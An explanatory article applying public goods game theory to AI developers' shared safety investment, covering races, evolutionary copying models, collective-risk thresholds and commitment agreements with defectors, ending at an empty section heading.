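# Defectors and shared safety investment in AI races

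## Shared safety investment as a public good

AI safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power that AI developers spend, and the delays they accept, to keep their systems from doing harm. It includes testing models before release, researching how they work and how people can control them, protecting them against theft and misuse, and sometimes holding back a product that fails its tests. The developer that invests keeps part of the benefit, and the rest reaches everyone, including rival developers, whether or not they have invested anything themselves.

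Economists call a benefit that reaches everybody in this way a public good. Nobody can shut others out of it (it is non-excludable), and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else (it is non-rivalrous). A stable climate is the usual example. Oil is a private good, because its owner can withhold it and burning it uses it up. A satellite network is a club good, because the operator can lock out non-subscribers but an extra subscriber takes nothing from the others. Fish in the open ocean are a common good, because any boat can catch them but the stock can run out.

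Public goods are hard to fund because each party wants the good to exist but would rather someone else paid for it. A party that does not contribute is a defector, whether it openly stays out of a joint effort or joins and then breaks its word. Grey and Segerie (2025) give a corporate example in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI. A company gains when its competitors improve their security, because the industry then has fewer weak points, but it would prefer to avoid the expense of doing the same. When most companies reason like this, they all end up with less safety than they would have chosen together.

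### Which parts of safety are shared

The inputs to safety work are ordinary private goods. A chip running a safety test cannot train a product at the same moment, and a researcher usually works for one employer. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 Oxford report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, points out that the outputs are different. A company that finds a better way to read what is going on inside a model can keep it behind intellectual property law for a while. But researchers in this field habitually post their papers and release their code, and the method eventually shapes practice elsewhere. The protection spreads even further. Precautions that prevent an accident whose effects would have crossed borders protect people in every country, including those whose governments and companies did nothing.

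Published safety methods and avoided catastrophes are both public goods, but a developer has far more control over who benefits from the first. Until it publishes a method, the method is closer to a club good, and the developer could choose to share it only with companies that contribute something in return. No developer can limit the benefit of an avoided catastrophe this way, so one that spent nothing on prevention is exactly as safe from it as those that paid.

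Even the publishable part is only partly a public good, because safety work and capability work overlap. Blomquist and colleagues list some safety work that separates cleanly from making models more powerful: tools that detect harmful output, test protocols, incident-response plans and shutdown mechanisms. Research on getting advanced models to pursue the intended goals is not separable in this way, because it requires a deep understanding of those models, and anything that makes a system more reliable also makes it a better product. A developer that publishes such research gives its rivals a commercial advantage as well as a safeguard. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that the "public good" label could backfire, since companies that expect to give away their discoveries may choose to do less research.

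Companies will invest in some safety without any agreement, because they keep the benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much they will invest. In its setup, one provider sells access to a large language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that put a chatbot on their websites. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, and this training helps every firm. The provider then bargains over its fee with each firm separately, and each firm can add safety training that helps only itself.

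Competition generally pushes the firms in this model to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. A safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs and lets it take business from its rivals, but taking that business does not benefit the industry. The base model's provider faces something closer to a public goods problem. Every firm benefits from a safer base model, but the provider receives only the share of that benefit it can win in bargaining, so it may invest too little. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but they do not because each negotiates alone. When the provider spends more on safety, the firms spend less, and they spend nothing if the provider does enough, but the total never falls. A legal minimum standard, which Tsoy assumes regulators enforce perfectly, does not reduce investment either, but a very strict one could drive the provider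 out of the market.

The model excludes catastrophic risks by design and covers frequent, lower-impact errors that more training data steadily reduces. It therefore gives a reason to expect companies to pay for reliability that customers notice and can trace to a seller. This reasoning doesn't extend to preventing a catastrophe that would also harm competitors and bystanders, because the company that prevented it couldn't charge those who benefited.

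How much a company itself gains from investing in safety depends partly on law. Grey and Segerie contrast AI with pharmaceuticals, where companies compete fiercely and face strong pressure to reach the market early, but rarely race to cut safety. Regulators can refuse approval, courts can award large damages, and doctors and patients avoid drugs they distrust. All of these make harm to other people costly for the manufacturer. In September 2025, Grey and Segerie judged that AI development largely lacked such mechanisms.

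### The linear public goods game

Theorists usually use a simple game to study the part of safety investment that stays public. Each of N players decides whether to contribute an amount c to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of r, and all N players share it equally, including defectors, who contributed nothing. If k players contribute, each contributor gets rkc/N − c and each defector gets rkc/N.

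Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2014), in *Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?*, run many of their simulations with five players and a multiplication factor of r = 3. If each contribution is 1 and all five players contribute, the pool of 5 grows to 15, and each player receives 3 and nets 2. If one player defects, the pool of 4 grows to 12 and each player receives 2.4. The defector nets the full 2.4, while the other four net 1.4 each. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 0.

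So the defector gains 0.4 by not contributing, and the other four lose 0.6 each. The gain is 0.4 whatever the others do, because a contributor gets back only r/N of each unit it contributes, here 0.6. Whenever r is between 1 and N, the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by not contributing. Han and colleagues also let contributors cut a defector's share to a fraction ψ of their own, called the restriction factor. The game described here has ψ = 1, which means no restriction.

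If r is larger than N, a player gets back more than it puts in and will contribute out of self-interest. Blomquist and colleagues raise the related possibility that a great power might have so much at stake, and such large resources, that it pays for safety whatever others do. They add that great powers acting alone may provoke each other into racing.

### What a race adds

In the plain game, a defector saves only the cost of contributing, but an AI developer that skips precautions also saves time. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes this advantage in a model of competing developers with two moves: Safe, which means developing slowly and paying for precautions, and Unsafe, which means skipping them and moving faster. The developer that finishes first wins a large prize.

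Suppose the five players also compete for a prize worth 10, which goes to the fastest player and is split in a tie. If all five contribute, they tie, and each nets 4, with 2 from the pool and 2 from the prize. A lone defector gets 2.4 from the pool plus the whole prize, for a total of 12.4, while the others still get 1.4 each. The prize therefore raises the gain from defecting alone from 0.4 to 8.4. A player who contributes while the other four defect also gives up more than before, since it nets −0.4 and would have received 2 by defecting.

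The prize also gives players a reason to defect even when the public good is very productive. Without a prize, nobody has a reason to defect when r is 6, above the number of players, since each player gets 5 if everyone contributes and a lone defector gets 4.8. With the prize, those payoffs become 7 and 14.8. On these numbers, a government or foundation that made safety research far more productive would therefore not remove the motive to race.

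More competitors make an Unsafe winner more likely because, as Han and colleagues explain, a larger group is more likely to contain at least one Unsafe player, who then wins. If each developer independently has a 10 per cent chance of cutting corners, the chance that at least one does so is 19 per cent with two developers and 41 per cent with five. These figures leave out the risk that an Unsafe developer brings disaster on itself. The race model includes that risk, and if it is large enough, Safe becomes the better move.

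### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

The linear game adds up contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that many public goods do not work this way by comparing the sum with two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the level of the smallest contribution. The standard illustration is a low island where each resident builds a stretch of the sea wall, and the water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for the same cure and one success is enough.

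The table gives the net payoffs under each rule for five players and a cost of 1, scaled so that full contribution is always worth 3 to each player before costs.

| Rule | All contribute | One defects: the defector | One defects: each of the other four | Nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Best shot | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

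Among five players, a single defector reduces the good by a fifth under total effort and not at all under best shot. Under the weakest-link rule, the defector destroys the good, and the other four players' contributions are wasted. Hirshleifer describes this as each individual holding a veto over the total.

The same veto makes defection unattractive, because the defector loses the good too. Free-riding should therefore be rarest with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods, where everyone would prefer that someone else contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction with people who moved in sequence and found strong support for it.

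A weakest-link good discourages defection because the defector also suffers from its loss. This would help AI safety if there were no race, but a large enough private prize outweighs that loss. With the prize of 10 added to the weakest-link row, the lone defector gets 10 instead of the 4 it would get under full contribution, even though the shared good is lost.

AI safety includes all three kinds of public good. Blomquist and colleagues class common standards for assessing safety as a total-effort good, since they need broad participation, and warn that developers may move to places with lighter rules. They class a breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) as a best-shot good, because one discovery could serve everyone. Basic monitoring wherever people build or use AI is a weakest-link good, since unsafe development anywhere could endanger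 everyone.

Avoiding catastrophe is probably somewhere between a weakest-link and a total-effort public good. Suppose each of five developers has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster if careful and a 20 per cent chance if careless. The chance of at least one disaster is about 5 per cent if all five are careful, 23 per cent if one is careless, and 67 per cent if all five are careless. In this illustration, a lone defector makes a disaster between four and five times as likely, but the other developers' care still reduces the risk substantially.

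### How strategies spread by copying

The models so far assume that each player works out its best move. Much of the formal work on AI races instead uses evolutionary game theory, which studies which strategies spread when players copy those who do better. The field began in 1973 with a mathematical account of animal contests (Han 2023, *Evolutionary game theory*). Payoffs, which originally represented an animal's reproductive success, now represent how well a company or country is doing.

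The method starts with a finite population of Z players, often 100, each with a fixed strategy such as "contribute" or "defect". They play the game in randomly drawn groups, which gives each strategy an average payoff. Then comes the copying step. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) describes it in terms of two players drawn at random, a focal individual and a role model. The focal individual compares payoffs and switches to the role model's strategy with probability

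p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(F − f)))

where f is the focal individual's payoff and F the role model's. This is the Fermi function, which modellers borrowed from physics. The number β, the intensity of selection, measures how strongly players respond to a difference. At β = 0 they ignore payoffs and switch half the time. At very high β they almost always copy someone who is doing better and almost never someone who is doing worse. With β = 0.1, a common choice, a payoff advantage of 0.4 gives a switching probability of 51 per cent and an advantage of 10 gives 73 per cent.

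Copying alone can never bring back a strategy that has died out. The modellers therefore let a player occasionally switch at random, which stands for experiment or error. They usually assume that this happens so rarely that each newcomer's strategy either takes over the whole population or vanishes before the next newcomer appears. The population then moves between uniform states, everyone contributing or everyone defecting, and what matters is how easily a single newcomer can tip it from one to the other. The chance that a lone newcomer's strategy takes over is its fixation probability:

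ρ = 1 / (1 + Σᵢ Πⱼ T⁻(j)/T⁺(j))

Here T⁺(j) is the chance that the number of players using the strategy rises from j to j + 1 in one step, and T⁻(j) is the chance that it falls to j − 1. The product runs over j from 1 to i, and the sum runs over i from 1 to Z − 1. If payoffs made no difference, ρ would be 1/Z, or 1 per cent in a population of 100.

In the five-player game with Z = 100 and β = 0.1, a single defector among contributors earns about 0.42 more than they do on average (slightly above 0.4 because players do not meet themselves). The formulas then give its strategy a 4.2 per cent probability of taking over, four times the neutral figure. A single contributor among defectors has a 0.06 per cent probability of taking over. The population is thus 67 times as likely to tip towards defection as to tip back, and in the long run it spends 98.5 per cent of its time with everyone defecting.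 Most results in this literature are reported as these long-run shares of time, which modellers call the stationary distribution.

There is also a shortcut. One strategy is risk-dominant over another if, in a large population, it is the more likely of the two to take over when each starts as a single newcomer. For a two-player game, A is risk-dominant over B when

π(A,A) + π(A,B) > π(B,A) + π(B,B)

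where π(A,B) is what A earns against B. In a larger group one adds up a strategy's payoffs over every possible mix of players. A contributor in the five-player game earns −0.4, 0.2, 0.8, 1.4 or 2 as the number of contributors, itself included, rises from one to five, which sums to 4. A defector earns 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 or 2.4 as the number of contributors rises from none to four, which sums to 6. Defection is risk-dominant. The test does not depend on β, so it is a convenient way to find out where a proposed remedy changes the direction of the drift.

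Copying is most naturally read as competitive pressure among a handful of AI companies. Grey and Segerie describe how one company's decision to cut safety testing improves its expected market position and worsens everyone else's, so the others feel pressure to match the cut. This doesn't require any executive to solve a game. The random switches can represent companies trying a policy before they know its payoff.

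The model fits AI development less well in its population of 100, which is a lot of frontier developers, and population size affects the result. If the population is only the five players, all in the same group every time, the same formulas with the same β put the long-run share of time in universal defection at 60 per cent instead of 98.5 per cent. Chance mostly determines the outcome in so small a population unless the players respond much more sharply to payoffs, as they do with β = 1, which brings the share back to 98 per cent. Nobody has measured β for AI companies, so a precise percentage from one of these models deserves less trust than the direction in which it moves.

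Copiers can also go wrong where calculators would not. With r = 6 and no prize, a calculating player keeps contributing when everyone else does, because contributing earns 5 and defecting earns 4.8. If one player defects, a copier sees the defector earning 4.8 and the contributors 3.8, and copies the defector, although the defection left everyone worse off. Real companies presumably both copy and calculate. They watch each other closely, but they also have strategy departments and lawyers, and they can anticipate regulation.

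A deeper problem is that copying requires visible payoffs and many rounds. Revenue and release dates are easy to see, but a prevented catastrophe is not. A developer that skips precautions and gets lucky therefore looks like a success worth copying while its luck holds. If the race ends with a single decisive winner or a single disaster, there may be no later rounds in which developers could correct this mistake.

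## Safety norms without enforcement

AI developers can ignore much of the guidance written for them without penalty. A 2019 survey found 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI research, nearly nine in ten of them released since 2016. Travis LaCroix and Aydin Mohseni cite that count in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* and work out when developers might follow such norms without enforcement.

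In the linear game, every contribution adds a little to the pool. LaCroix and Mohseni use a threshold instead. Players form groups of N, and each starts with an endowment of 1. Following the norm costs a fraction c of the endowment, which stands for time and money spent on precautions or for lucrative projects turned down. If enough members of the group contribute, nobody suffers any further loss. If too few do, then with probability q every member loses a fraction m of the endowment, whether or not they contributed. Both q and m describe the danger as the players perceive it, which may differ from the real danger. The expected payoffs are:

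| | Threshold met | Threshold missed |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | 1 − c | 1 − qm − c |
| Defector | 1 | 1 − qm |

Suppose a group of five needs three contributors, with c = 0.2, q = 0.8 and m = 0.5. Each player then loses 0.4 on average if the group misses the threshold. A player's best move depends on how many of the other four contribute.

| Others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from defecting |
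|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.8 | 1 |

A player can gain by contributing only if they are pivotal, meaning their contribution tips the group over the threshold. If fewer than two others contribute, the money is wasted, and if more than two do, the group succeeds anyway. A pivotal player keeps 1 − c by contributing and 1 − qm by defecting, so contributing is better only if qm is larger than c.

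Players who calculate their best move can therefore settle on either no contributors or exactly three, none of whom can gain by stopping. This is an improvement on the linear game, where defecting was always the best move. But when three contribute, the two defectors keep 1 each while the contributors keep 0.8, so everyone would rather be one of the defectors. There are ten possible sets of three contributors, and no rule for choosing among them.

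### The collective-risk experiment

The game goes back to a laboratory experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Groups of six students received €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. If it fell short, everyone lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, which they knew in advance.

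A player who gave an equal share of the target, €20, kept €20 if the group succeeded. A player who gave nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep €4 at 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Groups succeeded more often at higher risk, with five of ten reaching the target at 90 per cent, one of ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent. Half the groups still failed at 90 per cent, and many of those came close to the target. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* describes this as the worst possible result, because the players pay most of the cost and still risk losing the rest of their money.

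### When copying spreads the norm

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, turned the experiment into an evolutionary model, and LaCroix and Mohseni's model is very close to it. If a fraction x of a large population contributes and groups form at random, a player in a group of N with a threshold of M contributors is pivotal with probability

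Γ(x) = C(N−1, M−1) · x^(M−1) · (1−x)^(N−M)

where C(N−1, M−1) counts the ways of picking M−1 contributors from the other N−1 members. Contributors do better than defectors on average when Γ(x) is larger than c/(qm).

In the worked example, c/(qm) is 0.5, but Γ(x) peaks at 0.375, when half the population contributes. A pivotal player gains by contributing, but players are pivotal too rarely, so copying leads to universal defection from any starting point.

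Halving the cost to 0.1 lowers the hurdle to 0.25, and contributors then earn more than defectors when they make up between 29 and 71 per cent of the population. If more than 29 per cent contribute at the start, the population moves to a stable mixture with 71 per cent contributors; if fewer do, contribution dies out. In the stable mixture, contributors and defectors earn the same on average, so neither has a reason to copy the other. About one group in seven still misses its threshold.

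Santos and Pacheco mostly study groups of six that need three contributors to succeed, where contributing has a cost of 0.1 and players in a group that fails risk losing everything they have. By their formula, contribution cannot survive unless the risk of that loss after a failure exceeds 29 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent, contributors must first make up 20 per cent of the population, and their share then settles at 63 per cent. If the loss is certain after a failure, these figures are 12 and 74 per cent.

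Chance can also move a small population past the starting barrier. Santos and Pacheco simulate 50 players who occasionally switch strategy at random, and find that under high risk contributors are usually in the majority, whatever their initial share. LaCroix and Mohseni use 100 players, a selection intensity of 5 and a mutation rate of 0.10. At these settings, a player has a 73 per cent chance of copying another whose payoff is 0.2 higher, and random switching is frequent enough to keep the population from settling permanently.

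Santos and Pacheco find four patterns. In the first, universal defection is the only stable state. In the second and third, a mixed state is also stable, but the population spends most of its time near defection in one and near the mixture in the other. In the fourth, which is rare, universal contribution is the only stable state. Lower costs, smaller groups and a higher perceived loss all move the population away from the first pattern. A higher threshold generally makes success less likely, although they add that it can raise the share of contributors in the mixed state if the population gets there.

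### Small groups and a shared disaster

LaCroix and Mohseni advise policymakers to seek agreement in small, decentralised groups such as laboratories and professional organisations. Santos and Pacheco's formula shows how much group size matters. The table assumes an expected loss of 0.4 from failure and a threshold of half the group, rounded up.

| Group size | Contributors needed | Highest chance of being pivotal | Cost above which contribution cannot survive |
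|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 5 | 26% | 0.10 |
| 20 | 10 | 18% | 0.07 |

In a large group, one player's contribution makes little difference to whether the group succeeds. Contributors and defectors are therefore in successful groups about equally often, but defectors save the cost of investing in safety.

Each group in the model faces its own disaster, which limits how well the model applies to AI. A group of five with three contributors is safe whatever the other 95 players do. This assumption is reasonable for an accident confined to one laboratory, and Santos and Pacheco likewise recommend local agreements for region-specific problems. But a catastrophe that would harm everyone puts all developers in one group, however many agreements they sign, and a small agreement leaves more outsiders who can still cause it.

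Suppose there are ten developers, with the same illustrative risks as before (1 per cent for a careful developer, 20 per cent for a careless one). If all ten are careless, the chance of at least one disaster is 89 per cent. If three of them agree to be careful and keep to the agreement, the chance falls to 80 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent only if all ten are careful.

With only one group, copying favors defectors, as it did in the linear game. If three of five developers contribute, each keeps 0.8 while the other two each keep 1. Contributors who copy the more successful players stop contributing, and the group falls below its threshold. Contributors persist in the simulations only because players compare themselves across many groups and contributors more often belong to groups that succeed, but frontier AI developers have no second industry to compare themselves with.

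LaCroix and Mohseni also favour voluntary participation, because parties willing to cooperate can find each other. Some evidence fits this. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and each scored at least 60 per cent. But early signatories also tended to score higher, and the Forum may have attracted companies that would have complied anyway.

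### Cheap norms and kept promises

The least controversial recommendation is to ask little of participants. LaCroix and Mohseni suggest starting with a few modest demands and strengthening them later, because accepting a package of many proposals means accepting all of them together. For the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO was drafting at the time, for example, they propose a common framework that lets each state fill in the details.

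A norm that is easy to follow is useful only if it prevents the harm. This is assumed in the model, where reaching the threshold gives full protection whether contributors pay 1 per cent of their endowment or 20 per cent. If developers shorten a safety test by leaving out the parts that delay a release, more of them may adopt it, but the risk may hardly change.

The model also leaves out the commercial lead that a player could gain in the race by defecting. If that lead adds 0.3 to the payoff from defecting in the worked example, the pivotal player gets 0.9 by defecting and 0.8 by contributing, so it defects. In general, the pivotal player contributes only if the expected loss qm exceeds the cost of precautions plus the value of the lead. In the example, a lead worth more than 0.4 would make the player defect even if precautions cost nothing.

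LaCroix and Mohseni also assume that players who say they will cooperate do so, though they acknowledge in a footnote that promises can be dishonest. The effect of a broken promise depends on how many players promise. If exactly three of five promise to contribute and one cheats, the group misses its threshold. The cheat gets 0.6 instead of 0.8, and the two honest contributors get 0.4 each. If four promise and one cheats, the group still meets its threshold and the cheat gets 1. An extra signatory therefore protects the group against a single failure, but also gives each signatory a reason to be the one that fails. An agreement that takes effect only once enough parties have joined can make the threshold explicit, but it still needs them to comply.

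The White House commitments show how hard compliance is to check. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. The average for protecting model weights, the numerical parameters needed to copy a model, was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

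A company could score low without cheating, because companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, they may have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and some signatories largely do not develop models. But the government set up no monitoring, so neither the public nor a rival could tell a company that quietly complied from one that did nothing. A developer needs to know which companies complied to judge whether its own contribution would be pivotal.

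### Raising the perceived risk

Milinski's experiment supports the idea that people contribute more when they think failure is dangerous. In the AI model, only the product of the probability and size of the loss (qm) matters, so a 10 per cent chance of losing everything has the same effect as a certain loss of a tenth. LaCroix and Mohseni want developers to estimate both numbers accurately, but add that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it.

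This advice depends on players knowing where the threshold is. In the experiments in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, groups that knew the location of a dangerous threshold were almost certain to avoid it, even if they were unsure how bad crossing it would be. Cooperation collapsed when groups did not know where the threshold was.

Suppose the five players in the worked example think the required number of contributors is equally likely to be one, two, three, four or five. Whatever the others do, a player then has a one-in-five chance of making the contribution that meets the threshold. Contributing saves that player 0.08 on average but gives up 0.2, so each player always does better by defecting. Yet everyone would keep 0.8 if all contributed and only 0.6 if nobody did. This is the linear public goods game again, with a multiplication factor of 2. Nobody knows how many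 careful developers it takes to prevent an AI catastrophe, so this version seems closer to the real situation than one with a known threshold of three.

There may be no single number of defectors at which a group becomes unsafe. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (2026) models a risk of failure that rises with each defector, but by less each time. If each defector leaves a group with 80 per cent of its previous chance of survival, the first adds 20 percentage points to the risk and the fifth adds 8. One player's contribution to safety therefore reduces the risk most when everyone else contributes too. The model also includes a threshold number of contributors, which triggers a protective measure that reduces the remaining risk for the whole group, including defectors.

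If shared safety investment succeeds in lowering risk, it could weaken the motive to keep investing. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026), the level of cooperation, its cost and the risk of failure all affect one another. Players can sustain cooperation when risk is low, but only if it costs them very little, and the population can always end up with everyone free-riding.

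Listeners may also see through exaggeration. Colo (2022), in *Cassandra's Curse*, models an expert who cares about everyone's welfare and advises people whose activities cause a shared harm. Each person gives too little weight to the damage done to others, so the expert has a reason to overstate it, and the people being advised know this. If there are many of them or the damage is mild, they ignore advice they cannot verify and act on what they already believed. Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, reach a similar result for large public good problems. Even persuasive communication may fail to influence the players who matter most here. In the experiment in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, it helped cooperative players to persist but did not move genuine free riders.

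A developer with verifiable evidence of danger can avoid the credibility problem, but rivals may infer from its warning that it is ahead. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and OpenAI soon expanded its own restricted-access cybersecurity programme. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) notes that one cannot tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule, and uses a model to examine how such a warning might speed up a race.

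In that model, one laboratory finds evidence of a hazard and decides whether to publish it. Publication lets outsiders defend themselves, for example by patching software. A rival learns that rushing is more dangerous than it thought, but also that the laboratory has probably made progress. If the second inference is strong enough, the rival accelerates, at least some of the time. Laboratories with the most valuable leads lose the most when a rival accelerates, so they stay silent more often.

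Such a warning can still make everyone safer. Suppose the defences reduce the probability of an accident by 5 percentage points, while a rival's acceleration would add 8 points and happens half the time. The warning then lowers the overall risk by 1 point. If acceleration were certain, the warning would raise the risk by 3 points, and a laboratory whose only motive was to reduce its own accident risk would not publish it. Ding concludes that warnings made for this reason alone always lower expected accident risk. Outside rewards remove that guarantee because they can give a laboratory reason to publish a warning that does more harm than good. A subsidy brings out more warnings, but in part of the model it also makes each one more likely to prompt a rival to accelerate, and a subsidy is worth paying only when the laboratory would itself lose little in an accident.

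## Agreements made before contributing, and how to treat those who refuse

So far, players have had to decide whether to pay for precautions without knowing what the others would do. A developer willing to invest in shared safety could instead propose an agreement, see who signs, and only then decide whether to go ahead. Anyone who signs and then breaks the agreement owes compensation. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) studied this arrangement with two players in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* and found substantial cooperation as long as the cost of arranging the agreement stayed within certain limits.

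With two players, there is no agreement if one refuses. With five, four may sign while one refuses, and the four must then decide how to treat the outsider. Han and colleagues compare two responses in *Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?*, using the linear game described earlier. The signatories can decline to produce the good, or produce it and pay to reduce the outsider's share.

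### The five strategies

Before the game starts, any player may propose that everyone commit to contributing. The model has five strategies:

- Proposers offer the agreement, share the cost of arranging it (ε_P), and contribute.
- Unconditional contributors sign if someone asks them to, and contribute with or without an agreement. They never propose one.
- Commitment free-riders sign and contribute if someone else proposes, and defect if nobody does. They are second-order free-riders, because they contribute to the good but leave others to pay for the agreement.
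- Cheats sign and then contribute nothing. Each pays compensation δ, which the proposers share.
- Outsiders refuse to sign and never contribute.

Proposers follow one of two policies. Under AVOID, they cancel the project if the group contains any outsiders, and everyone gets zero. Under RESTRICT, they go ahead and jointly pay a further cost ε_R to reduce each outsider's share to a fraction ψ of a member's.

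For example, in the usual group of five, with r = 3, a contribution of 1 and both costs at 0.25, each member nets 1.95 if all five are proposers. The table shows what happens when four proposers meet one outsider.

| Policy | Each proposer | The outsider |
|---|---|---|
| AVOID | 0 | 0 |
| RESTRICT, ψ = 1 | 1.28 | 2.40 |
| RESTRICT, ψ = 0.5 | 1.54 | 1.33 |
| RESTRICT, ψ = 0.25 | 1.70 | 0.71 |
| RESTRICT, ψ = 0 | 1.88 | 0 |

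### What the agreement may cost, and what a cheat must pay

Proposers have to hold their own against commitment free-riders, who enjoy the agreement without paying to arrange it. They are risk-dominant over them if

ε_P ≤ c(r − 1)/H_N, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

The sum H_N appears because a lone proposer pays the whole cost, two proposers pay half each, and so on. In the example the limit is 0.88, so a cost of 0.25 is well below it. Han and colleagues write that this limit rises with group size, but with r fixed their formula shows it falling, to 0.68 for a group of ten.

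For cheats, the condition is

δ ≥ [(N − r)c + H_N ε_P] / (N H_(N−1))

which comes to about 0.25. This is surprisingly little, since a player who cheats in an otherwise honest group saves 0.4. At δ = 0.25 that cheat still comes out ahead. But risk-dominance adds up payoffs over every possible mix of players, and a lone proposer among four cheats collects compensation from all four. Those receipts make proposing a better strategy overall even though cheating pays in mostly honest groups. A signatory who calculates its own best move would need to face compensation above 0.4. With the race prize of 10 from the earlier example, the gain from cheating is 8.4, and the compensation would have to exceed that.

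In the simulations, raising the compensation well above the required level adds almost no benefit. The cost of arranging the agreement matters much more. With compensation of 2 and a population of 100, AVOID proposers account for 64 per cent of the long-run time when arranging costs 0.25, and 49 per cent when it costs 0.5. In the same game without an agreement, everyone defects 98.5 per cent of the time.

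Defectors never disappear permanently, though. When everyone proposes, an unconditional contributor does slightly better by saving its share of the arranging cost, so unconditional contributors can gradually replace proposers. Defectors then take over, because unconditional contributors have no protection against them. Once defectors dominate, they earn nothing from one another, so proposers can return. This cycle looks like a realistic danger for a safety agreement that has worked for some time, because its members may start to see the inspectors as an unnecessary expense.

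All of these results assume that some institution penalizes cheats, as Han and colleagues state explicitly. This is a large assumption for AI developers, because no such institution enforced their promises to the White House.

### How much restriction is enough

RESTRICT is risk-dominant over outsiders if

Σ rkc(1 − ψ)/(k + ψ(N − k)) ≥ (N − r)c + H_N(ε_P + ε_R)

where k is the number of proposers and the sum runs from 1 to N − 1. Each term on the left is the difference between a member's share and an outsider's in a group with k proposers. The right-hand side collects the net cost of contributing and the costs of the agreement. It equals 3.14 in the example. The left-hand side is 3.82 at ψ = 0.5 and 2.89 at ψ = 0.6, and the two sides are equal at about 0.57. An outsider who keeps more than 57 per cent of a member's share is therefore too well off for the policy to work.

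To do better than AVOID, restriction must pass a harder test. The same sum has to reach

(N − 1)c + H_N ε_R + H_(N−1) ε_P

which is 5.09, and this requires ψ below about 0.38. Refusal sets a high standard because it leaves the outsider with nothing and costs the proposers no fees: they do not pay to arrange an agreement that they have called off. When ψ is between 0.38 and 0.57, restriction holds outsiders back, but refusal does so more effectively. (Both formulas also charge for restriction in groups that have no outsider to restrict. Removing that charge moves the limits only to 0.58 and 0.39.)

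In the simulations, the policy deteriorates quickly as ψ rises. With a restriction cost of 0.5, proposers dominate the population 70 per cent of the time at ψ = 0.25. At ψ = 0.5, they dominate it 36 per cent of the time and outsiders 50 per cent. Restriction can be weaker when the good is more productive, because members gain more by going ahead. If r were 4.5 instead of 3, restriction would beat refusal at any ψ below 0.54.

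### A benefit that members cannot withhold

At ψ = 1, restriction keeps nobody out. Every term in the sum is zero while the right-hand side is still positive, so restriction can never be risk-dominant over outsiders, however little payoff the members give up to impose it. AVOID does not depend on ψ, since there is no good to share when the group contains an outsider. It is risk-dominant over outsiders whenever ε_P is below N(r − 1)c, which is 10 in the example. Han and colleagues conclude that unless some restriction is possible, it is better to refuse to play with those who will not commit.

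Protection from a global catastrophe has ψ = 1. A safety method that its developer keeps private may have ψ close to 0. A consortium of developers would probably produce some of each. Suppose half of its members' benefit is knowledge they can keep from outsiders, and the other half is a lower risk of catastrophe. An outsider then gets half of a member's benefit, so ψ = 0.5. By the formulas, restriction would work against outsiders, but refusing to produce the good would work better. Restriction would beat refusal only if the members could withhold at least 62 per cent of the benefit. Members can raise that proportion by tying an excludable benefit to the non-excludable good, as some environmental treaties do with trade restrictions.

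Even these limits are probably too high for safety research. In the model, whatever the outsider loses goes to the members, and the table shows their payoff rising from 1.28 to 1.88 as ψ falls from 1 to 0. This makes sense for food or money, but knowledge is non-rivalrous, so a laboratory learns no more from a paper because its competitor cannot read it. If the members' own share stays the same whatever the outsider receives, restriction works against outsiders only when ψ is below 0.48, and beats refusal only when ψ is below 0.15. The consortium with ψ = 0.5 would then be above both limits.

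Withholding safety knowledge can also make the members less safe, an effect not included in the model. An outsider without the best methods is more likely to cause an accident, which may harm everyone. Restriction is better suited to cases where the members can withhold something other than safety, such as customers or computing power.

### Why larger groups favour restriction

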